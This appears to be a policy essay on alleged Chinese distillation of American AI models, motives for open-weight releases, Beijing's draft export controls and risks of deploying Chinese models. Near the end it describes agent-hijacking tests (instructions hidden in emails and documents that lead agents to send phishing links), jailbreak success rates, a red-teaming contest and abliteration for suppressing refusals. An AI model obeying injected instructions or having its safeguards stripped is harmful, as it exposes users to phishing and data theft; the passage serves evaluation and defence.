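| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
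|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before February 23, 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | before February 23, 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | before February 23, 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would double-count. At its peak, the traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, so the exchanges were evidently automated.

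Anthropic has fairly strong grounds for naming the companies. It says that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted that company's product plans. Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with these companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on chips. But OpenAI and Google reported similar activity.

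It is harder to establish what the developers did with the answers. Chinese customers can't buy Claude directly, so many go through resellers that hide where requests come from. Uren writes that these resellers also serve students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, often at 70% to 90% below the official price, and that some sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese AI developers. A developer can therefore obtain Claude's answers without prompting it. And some of a Chinese company's own traffic may come from engineers who just want help with their code. Anthropic says it can tell distillation from ordinary use because distillation produces huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few abilities.

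The White House took up the complaint on April 23. Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models, according to a memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

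In the memo, the government promised more information sharing among American developers, help with detection and work on ways to hold the culprits accountable. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major US response to the industry's complaints. Uren was unimpressed because the government had committed only to exploring punitive measures. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argued that Washington was using the issue of distillation to align Congress and the executive branch behind one agenda.

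### The September advisory

The NSA, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and FBI (2026) made the most detailed official accusation in a joint advisory published on September 8. They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and the smaller developer StepFun took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from late 2024 onwards, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

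The agencies list source models for each company. For example, they say that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen's programming and customer-service dialogue, and that MiniMax used Claude and Gemini for its M2 model. They also say that StepFun used several versions of Claude and GPT-5 to improve Step 4's programming skills. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reports that Z.ai allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. That timing is plausible because GPT-5.5 was available by the end of April and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai also credits that model's gains to post-training, the stage at which distillation helps most.

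The agencies' account of DeepSeek conflicts with the company's release dates. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. It later published updates under the same names, which explains why some of the twelve are on the list.

| Source model named by the agencies | Released | First DeepSeek release that could plausibly have used it |
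|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | V3.1 at the earliest, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

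So the claim that DeepSeek used these models for the V3 family could be true if "V3" includes the updated version V3.2. But the stated period can't be right for GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5, because nobody could have distilled either model by mid-2025. The later models also can't explain R1, the model that shook the stock market. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one of the smaller GPT models on the list came out early enough for that.

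The other lists have oddities too. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, one of M2's supposed sources. Moonshot's list includes a Google image model twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence lets Moonshot use it. The agencies may have collected every American model a company had been seen using and attached the whole list to its best-known products. If so, the records of access could be sound, but the lists would be poor evidence of which data trained which model.

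The agencies make a better point when they call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading. The figure leaves out a lot, including earlier research. They object that it omits the data they say DeepSeek obtained by distillation, but that data would have been cheap. At $15 per million tokens, a common price for Claude Sonnet's output, a billion tokens costs $15,000. If distillation saved DeepSeek a large sum, the saving was in research and computing that American companies had already paid for.

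The agencies base their claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence for it. A company that sends millions of prompts to Claude must find the answers useful, but the number of prompts doesn't show how good its model would have been without those answers.

### Could Kimi K3 have come from Fable 5?

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of drawing on Claude Fable 5 to develop K3 and of building an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation, saying that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and that researching, distilling, training and launching a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Other AI researchers also objected that there was no evidence for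 the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Xia's dates leave out the first few days that Fable was available. Anthropic launched the model on June 9, switched it off on June 12 because of the Commerce Department's order, and restored it around July 1. Moonshot could therefore have had access for about 18 days before it announced K3 on July 16, about three in June and 15 in July.

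Alibaba's exchanges with Claude averaged about 1.6 million a day from May to July. At a tenth of that rate, Moonshot could have collected about 3 million exchanges in eighteen days, nearly four times the number of examples DeepSeek used to improve the 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Moonshot could also have started quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

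Training on the data would not take long either. If each exchange were 2,000 tokens long, 3 million exchanges would total 6 billion tokens. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter, so one pass through the data would need around 4 × 10²¹ operations. A thousand high-end chips could do that in less than a day. But if the first stage of K3's training covered 30 trillion tokens, it needed 5,000 times as much computation, and Moonshot must have done nearly all of it before Fable 5 existed.

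Fable 5 could therefore have improved K3's final post-training, but it can't be the source of most of K3's ability. Moonshot also had less than 18 days to use it, because the finished model had to be tested before launch. Xia's joke is a good answer to the idea that Moonshot copied K3 wholesale, but not to the agencies' claim that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data, for which they give no amount. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, which is consistent with the agencies' claim.

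Moonshot had many months to query older models and could have learned more from them. But the other 17 entries on the agencies' list for Moonshot all date from 2025 or earlier, and K3 matched the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, neither of which is on the list. Either the list is incomplete or K3 gained much of its ability in some other way.

### How much does distillation contribute?

Mahmood argues that the steady gap between Chinese and American models points to copying. Chinese models had stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023, and Mahmood thinks distillation would naturally produce such a steady gap, while independent innovation would be very unlikely to. China's commerce ministry draws the opposite conclusion from the timing, saying that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to be copies.

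Neither argument is convincing. Distillation does produce a lag, because a developer can't copy a model that nobody can use yet. But learning from published research, hiring experienced staff or having fewer chips would also produce one. Mahmood's argument also requires a steadier gap than the one on general tests, which shrank to two or three months by the autumn of 2026. The ministry overlooks how fast a developer can fine-tune a model it has already trained.

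The models' behaviour is also ambiguous evidence. DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, and the House Select Committee on China concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably unlawfully distilled OpenAI's models to create R1. But by 2024 the web was full of text copied from ChatGPT, and a model trained on web pages could learn to do this even if its developer had never used OpenAI's API.

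Token counts give only a rough idea of how much the copying matters. The agencies cite billions of tokens, and frontier models train on trillions, so distilled text could be well under 1% of the total. A small share can still have a large effect, as DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen showed, because distilled text teaches the model how to use what it already knows. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much these campaigns speed up Chinese AI. A proper estimate would require training the same base model with and without the American data, which only the developers are equipped to do.

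DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero is better evidence that Chinese developers can make advances themselves. DeepSeek trained it before R1, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. It learned to work through hard problems step by step without any examples of another model's reasoning. Copying does not explain that result, even if the training data for V3, its base model, included some ChatGPT text. DeepSeek published the method, and developers elsewhere adopted it.

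Distillation probably helps most in areas where Chinese models have caught up fastest, such as programming and using software tools. Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax focused their distillation on these. Distillation may also help developers avoid some approaches that fail, a benefit that token counts don't measure.

### What American developers can do about it

The agencies advise American developers to look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately run at maximum capacity, and to share what they find with rivals and cloud companies. Anthropic already does both, and has tightened checks on the types of account that distillers most often abused, including those for education, security research and startups.

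More controversially, the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training. But most suspects may be innocent. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 ordinary customers. Those customers would get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that don't harm legitimate customers, which would require a far more accurate detector or changes that affect only people training a model.

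Uren doubts that any of this will stop the trade, because resellers make money from many kinds of customer and will adapt to new restrictions. Shutting off a model for everyone, as the June order did with Fable 5, does stop it, but also leaves the model with no customers.

### What follows if the accusation is right

If distillation is as important as the agencies claim, protecting American APIs would do more to preserve the US lead than restricting who may download Chinese models. The published weights already contain whatever their developers learned from Claude or GPT, and those developers would keep that knowledge even if American companies stopped using their models.

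The agencies' evidence about the developers' conduct could justify lawsuits, sanctions or measures such as the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, a House bill introduced in April. Anthropic has suggested penalising the companies, pointing out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. But Uren reports that in June the administration held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List to avoid angering Beijing.

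Airbnb is in a different position from Alibaba. It breaks no promise to Anthropic by running Qwen on American servers, and it has paid Alibaba nothing. Someone who wants to stop Airbnb from using Qwen needs another argument, for instance that the model is unsafe or that widespread use helps Alibaba in ways other than payment. The case is stronger against a host that shares its K3 revenue with Moonshot, because that money could pay for more copying.

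## Is open release an instrument of Beijing's statecraft?

Chinese companies publish weights mainly because it brings them users, staff and investors. The Chinese state encourages and subsidises AI development, including open release, and gains from the results. There is much less evidence that Beijing directs the releases to make other countries dependent on China, though it could exploit dependence that arose for other reasons.

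The Republican chairmen of the two House committees went further when they opened their investigation in April. According to the Washington Examiner, they said China was spreading its models to weaken American alternatives and "embed CCP-aligned technology" in software supply chains. Their announcement, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. These companies compete with one another, and some have changed their positions on openness, so a claim about what "China" is doing needs evidence about who decides whether models are released openly.

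### What the companies gain

In March 2024, when Moonshot's own models were closed, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing a leading model "would very likely be irrational" and that laggards might do it to stir things up. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and Yang described open release as a mix of technical belief and market tactics. He said it did not improve the base model but could bring in customers, such as a startup that trained a legal agent on K2. Harvey later built its legal model on K3. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila, quotes both interviews with Yang.

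Li Zixuan, Z.ai's director of product, said a Chinese company could not enter the American market with a closed model because "people just don't accept your API" (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). An open model can instead reach American customers through an American host. Li also said DeepSeek's R1 had shown Z.ai that it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API.

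Alibaba can profit even if nobody pays for Qwen, because people who build on it may rent Alibaba's servers. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for computing. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the quarter ending in September 2025, though Qwen was only one of the reasons.

Kotasthane and colleagues offer five explanations for open release. None of them requires an order from Beijing, as the last column shows.

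| Explanation | Main evidence | What it implies about the state |
|---|---|---|
| Training is cheap, so companies give away less than it seems | Distillation, efficient designs, and developers building on each other's releases | The state need not be involved |
| Open models bring prestige | The world's reaction to R1 | Companies and the state both gain |
| Free models weaken American rivals' pricing | Competition from models that are good enough for most work | A company that is behind has its own reason to do this |
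| China can absorb the cost | Cheap capital, subsidies and a domestic price war | The state pays some of the cost but need not choose the strategy |
| Free models create demand for Chinese infrastructure | Alibaba's cloud business, and China's strength in energy equipment | Companies profit, and the state may help them |

Low training costs are the weakest explanation for open release. Kotasthane and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1, but that covers only the last stage of training, which built on the much more expensive V3. They also put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at about $200 million, enough that a company needs a good reason to give the model away.

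### Is a shortage of chips the reason?

Chinese developers may also publish weights because they lack the chips to serve many users themselves. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Webster says limited access to chips makes it hard for startups to serve users while training their next models.

Kotasthane and colleagues call this explanation a myth. They argue that running a model doesn't require the most advanced chips and that Chinese cloud providers have spare capacity. Luong cites utilisation of just 20–30% at data centres in regions with cheap power. Kotasthane and colleagues also point out that a shortage should make companies with more chips less likely to publish their models. Alibaba has the most computing power of any Chinese developer and publishes the most models.

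ByteDance, the large company behind TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max and of the most powerful Qwen 3.6, while the much smaller DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai published their flagships. A shortage of computing power would produce roughly this pattern. The idle data centres don't rule out a shortage, because they may have the wrong chips for large models or be too far from users. A shortage is probably one of the startups' reasons for publishing, but it can't explain why Alibaba publishes so many small models.

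### What the state encourages and pays for

The Chinese government promoted open-source AI years before ChatGPT appeared. Its 2017 AI plan encouraged open platforms, and later national plans repeated the goal. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI+ Initiative, which calls for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence" and for helping developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities.

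Local governments provide much of the practical help. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, provinces offer vouchers that cover 20–50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half. The government also subsidises the use of models. An article in Lawfare describes Chinese cities competing to reward AI companies while Washington debated how to penalise them.

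Most of this help doesn't appear to depend on openness, since cheap electricity is just as useful for running a closed model. Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested specifically in open-source AI, but Luong describes the amounts only as "millions", which is little compared with the cost of one frontier model.

Luong also links state support to the number of Chinese open models, which rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. American open models rose from 213 to 622 over the same period. The timing is weak evidence that the policy caused the Chinese growth, because the policy began in 2017 but the boom followed ChatGPT.

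The state also has a reason to want open models at home. Cheung and Wang explain that ministries, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country, but its developer could still withdraw the service. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to popular models.

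### The two loops

In *Two Loops*, Luong describes two feedback loops through which openness could serve Chinese industry. In the digital loop, developers adopt and improve the models. The physical loop runs through factories. For example, a manufacturer adapts a small open model to inspect its products, and the inspections generate data that improves the next version. At one factory in Guangdong, AI inspection using 5G cameras cut repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. American chip controls do little to stop the physical loop because small models need relatively little computing power.

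The physical loop is mainly a reason to use AI widely within China. Alibaba could supply Chinese factories with weights under private licences and get the same data, without letting anyone abroad download them. The loop therefore explains why Beijing wants cheap, adaptable models, but it is not evidence that Beijing plans to make foreigners dependent on them.

Luong is also ambivalent about intent. Kotasthane and colleagues quote Luong's description of the Chinese approach as "a coherent doctrine", but Luong also writes that whether China chose this approach or adapted to necessity is an open question. Chan (2026) told the House Select Committee on China in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, which fits Luong's emphasis on practical use.

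### Does Beijing direct the releases?

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, with a speech describing a "rare, historic opportunity" to promote open source, according to The Wire China. He also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. At the conference, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Cheung and Wang compare the organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago, but say the new body mainly provides access to models rather than loans.

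Xi's speech was less of a commitment to open weights than the headlines suggested. Webster points out that the second of Xi's four main points was about risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to the 2017 plan, which predates modern language models.

Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, has described the aim of influence abroad more openly than Xi. In a June 2026 article, Zhang argued that countries using Chinese open models would "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that accompany them, and called this "using technology to carry rules". The article shows that some Chinese scholars see open models as a tool of influence, but not that officials told Moonshot or Alibaba to publish theirs.

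The companies' behaviour suggests they make their own decisions. DeepSeek made R1 largely without direct state support. Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while managers put more emphasis on API revenue, according to Chinese media reports cited by Cheung and Wang. They would have had little reason to disagree if a ministry had already made the decision. Webster thinks Alibaba probably kept the best Qwen 3.6 model closed for business reasons.

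Beijing could stop the releases, as Webster says, so it evidently accepts them. Kotasthane and colleagues raise the possibility that officials recognised the political value of a trend they had not started and then encouraged it. The public record best fits that explanation, though outsiders might not know of private instructions to a company.

China's telecoms exports show what stronger evidence of state direction would look like. In 2006 state-controlled ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network, according to Sharma. Sharma thinks Beijing is following the same strategy with AI, and notes that Z.ai pitches "sovereign AI agents" to governments in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. But the AI examples Sharma gives are mostly company deals and training schemes. State loans to foreign governments to buy Chinese models and chips together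 would be much stronger evidence.

### The Chinese account

Chinese officials present open models as a global public good, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In their account, China is sharing a useful technology with countries that could not afford to develop it, while the United States tries to keep its lead by restricting others. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) accuses Washington of politicising technology and stigmatising Chinese companies.

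In *GT investigates*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Gao and Huang (2026) quote Chinese researchers who say Washington knows a ban would be hard to enforce. They argue that Washington is instead using security warnings and the threat of future rules to create a "chilling effect", so that companies avoid the models of their own accord. Gao and Huang point to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who recommended creating regulatory risk around Chinese models without banning them.

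Developers in poorer countries have received capable Chinese models at no charge, and China has gained from this too, including cloud customers and goodwill. But the United States also wants influence. According to CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, both governments' AI plans call for open models, which are becoming a source of soft power for each. Wanting influence therefore doesn't show that China's offer is harmful. It matters more whether countries that accept the models can later switch to others.

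### African developers can leave, at least for now

Sunflower, a language model for Uganda's many languages, shows how easily a developer can switch from a Chinese model to an American one. Its developer built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but used Google's Gemma for newer work. Munga says the smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run and can fit on a phone. The developer can also train them on speech, which matters in areas where many people can't read.

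Munga, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that African developers who adopt Qwen are choosing a product rather than taking sides, and would choose American models if those suited them better. Sunflower's developer switched to an American model while Qwen was still free and under no threat of being withdrawn. One project can't represent all of Africa, and a small team can change models more easily than a government with thousands of users. Still, the switch is hard to reconcile with the idea that building on a Chinese model ties a country to China.

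Other countries are deliberately hedging between the United States and China. Sharma reports that Southeast Asia's main regional models use a mixture of American and Chinese base models. Kotasthane and colleagues advise India to do much the same and avoid relying on either country.

### How dependence could form when nobody can recall the weights

Sharma describes a dependence on the next release. Suppose a health ministry runs an advice service on its own copy of Qwen, and Beijing stops Alibaba from publishing new versions. The service would keep working, but after a year its model would be out of date. To catch up, the ministry would have to pay for access to the new Qwen or move to another model and repeat its fine-tuning and testing.

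The supplier's power depends on how quickly other developers can offer a substitute. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that China could use access to its newest models as a bargaining chip if substitutes take 12 to 18 months to arrive. If they take only a few months, customers will leave and Alibaba will lose cloud business. Good substitutes already exist for small models like the ones Sunflower's developer uses. Substitutes would probably take longer for the largest models, where Chinese developers have a clearer lead among open releases.

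Licences can also create dependence. GLM-5.2's MIT licence gives Z.ai almost no leverage over users, but K3's licence requires big hosting businesses to reach an agreement with Moonshot. If the health ministry used K3 through such a host, its service would depend on that agreement, and Moonshot could demand more money at renewal. The ministry could avoid this by running its own copy, but it would need many expensive chips.

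Cloud services are harder to leave, because a customer may have its data and software there as well as its model, and staff trained to use the service. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model alongside it. It has also promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. American companies run similar training programmes, and Sharma notes that African projects to build national AI already rely heavily on American clouds and grants.

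According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), a speaker at a CNAS event in June warned of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which developing countries rely on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems. That could happen, but it would take much more than free weights, because an organisation can run Qwen on an American cloud.

Popular Chinese models would tie their users to China more strongly if they ran best on Chinese chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its latest model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. But Sharma says adapting a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days.

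China also has few advanced chips to spare. Liang told investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that production is limited. The House Select Committee on the CCP said in its April report on Chinese access to American technology that China cannot make frontier AI chips on the scale it wants and depends partly on foreign cloud computing. China is therefore unlikely to equip much of the developing world soon.

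In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Washington evidently had more influence over Malaysia's choice than Beijing did.

### Is Beijing closing the door?

In early July, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. The most restrictive option was barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

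Chinese legal scholars had already proposed ways to restrict only the most sensitive models. At a Supreme People's Court discussion in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers could release ordinary models after filing with a regulator, but frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Models important to national security would in principle stay unpublished.

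On October 16 the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). DIGITIMES reported that the draft covers top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents (*China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026). CNAS saw the draft as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open models (*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*).

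The details are more permissive than that suggests. The draft bans some exports outright, including core technology from models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). For technology that the draft merely restricts, the Commerce Ministry's explanation, which the state news agency Xinhua published, distinguishes several cases:

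| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access to a restricted model through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Publishes restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence, with approval almost as soon as the company files |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Subject to export controls |
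| Exports technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

Under these rules, Moonshot could publish a restricted model with little delay, while ByteDance might need a full licence to install an unpublished one for a bank in Brazil. This suggests the draft is not meant to end open release. But companies would have to file before publishing, which would give officials advance notice and a chance to start refusing permission later. The draft therefore makes open release easier to restrict in future, even though it restricts it little now.

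The ministry says it is preventing misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software, while keeping most technology freely exportable. It describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) also describes it as protecting core technologies while remaining open. The revision's generous treatment of open source supports that account. However, the ministry promises easier exports for some cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so it does intend to use access to reward partners.

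Under the ministries' announcement, one rule took effect immediately, requiring companies to register before they sell the listed technologies abroad or license them for foreign use. Public consultation on the rest of the draft closed on November 15. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights around the start of November, after the draft appeared, so the proposal did not stop the next major release.

In August, Kotasthane and colleagues predicted gradual restrictions from late 2028. They expected Beijing to wait until a few large companies dominated the Chinese market, foreign users found it hard to leave, and further open releases brought little advantage. The October draft came much sooner, but it still lets companies publish. The milder restrictions that Kotasthane and colleagues considered likely included a six-month delay between a model's API launch and the release of its weights. Such a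 delay would matter a great deal to foreign users, because the best Chinese models currently trail closed American ones by only a few months.

Webster suggests another reason for Beijing to wait. Chinese officials may expect new dangers to appear first in the more advanced American models, which would give the officials time to block a Chinese release. A serious incident could therefore change the policy quickly.

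The companies have their own reasons to restrict access. Alibaba kept its best Qwen 3.6 model closed. It later published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max but, like Moonshot, sought a share of outside hosts' revenue. Moonshot's API revenue has reportedly tripled since K3's release, so it now has more to lose when customers use another host. The best Chinese models may become more expensive for foreign users, or reach them later, even if Beijing never refuses a licence.

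## What risks does a company take on when it runs a Chinese model?

Running a Chinese model on American servers removes most of the risk that data will reach China, but the model's weaknesses remain. American models share most of these weaknesses, with the main exception of slanted answers about Chinese politics, though some Chinese models have done much worse in tests. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated a planted backdoor in any released Chinese model.

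| Risk | Chinese developer's API | American host | Private copy | Do American models share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Yes, directly | Only through a leak or an attack | Only through a leak or an attack | Much less, because their developers are not under Chinese law |
| Hijacked agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at rates that vary by model |
| Slant on Chinese politics | Yes, and the developer can add filters | Yes | Yes, unless retraining removes it | To a much smaller degree |
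| Insecure code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the evidence that political wording makes it worse concerns Chinese models |
| Planted backdoor | Possible, and the developer can add one later | Possible | Possible | Possible in principle |

### Data reaching China

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, reported that DeepSeek was sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a firm that Washington had designated a Chinese military company. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast* that China's National Intelligence Law can oblige developers to help the state. Neither source shows that Beijing has obtained an American company's prompts.

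Poor security can also expose data. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet that contained chat histories and secret keys, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). American companies leak data too, so this is a reason to check any supplier's security.

Neither problem arises in the same way with a private copy. The weights can't open a network connection, but the software that runs them can. A company should therefore inspect any code that comes with the weights and be careful about giving the model tools such as email or a web browser, which it could use to send data out.

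### Agents that obey an attacker

An agent reads emails, documents and web pages as it works. The model receives this material as tokens in the same stream as the user's instructions, and can mistake one for the other. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. In one test, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, planted an instruction to email everyone the user was due to meet. Each email contained a link that was presented as leading to meeting notes but could belong to the attacker. Running the model on a private server would not prevent this if the agent has permission to send email.

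CNAS says in its June 2026 report *Red Lines* that agents built on DeepSeek are 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. The figure comes from an evaluation that CAISI published on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran the hijacking tests in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

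The factor of 12 compares R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, with the American frontier models in the test. CNAS's summary omits both the model's name and the date. By June 2026, R1-0528 was a year old and DeepSeek had moved on to V4. The ratio also doesn't show how often attacks work. It would be 12 if attacks worked 12% of the time on DeepSeek's agents and 1% on American ones, but also if the rates were 60% and 5%, which would make the American agents unsafe too.

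CAISI separately tested jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk the model into doing something its developer has forbidden. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This risk matters most to companies that offer a chatbot to the public.

A newer Chinese model resisted hijacking much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, trying to make agents carry out four malicious tasks. They started with 31 publicly known attacks and used whichever worked best against each model. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

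CAISI then used a program that searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is weaker evidence of how the models rank.

The comparison also favoured the American closed models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers but tested the closed models through their APIs, with their developers' extra safeguards switched on. Some of the difference may therefore come from filters around the models, and a host could add filters to GLM-5.2 too. A company that runs the weights without filters gets only the protection that Z.ai trained into them.

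CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the 2025 results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI's favourable finding on GLM-5.2 suggests that it doesn't simply produce the results officials want.

American models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Every model failed at least once, but some failed far more often than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A company whose model is easier to hijack therefore also has to worry about attacks designed for other models.

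### Censored and slanted answers

In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Filters on DeepSeek's own service therefore can't explain the result, and a copy run by an American host would give similar answers.

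The political slant can depend heavily on the language. In late 2025, CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions and measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. An American travel company that tested its assistant only in English could miss how it answers a Chinese-speaking guest who asks about Taiwan. The slant would hardly matter for a model that only sorts invoices.

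Chinese law requires models, their outputs and their training data to reflect "Core Socialist Values", according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. American developers' choices also shape their models' answers. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's leaders are acutely aware that a model can carry its designers' worldview.

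Retraining can remove at least some of the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects that China censors. Anyone with the weights can also use a method called abliteration, which suppresses the internal activity that makes a model refuse.

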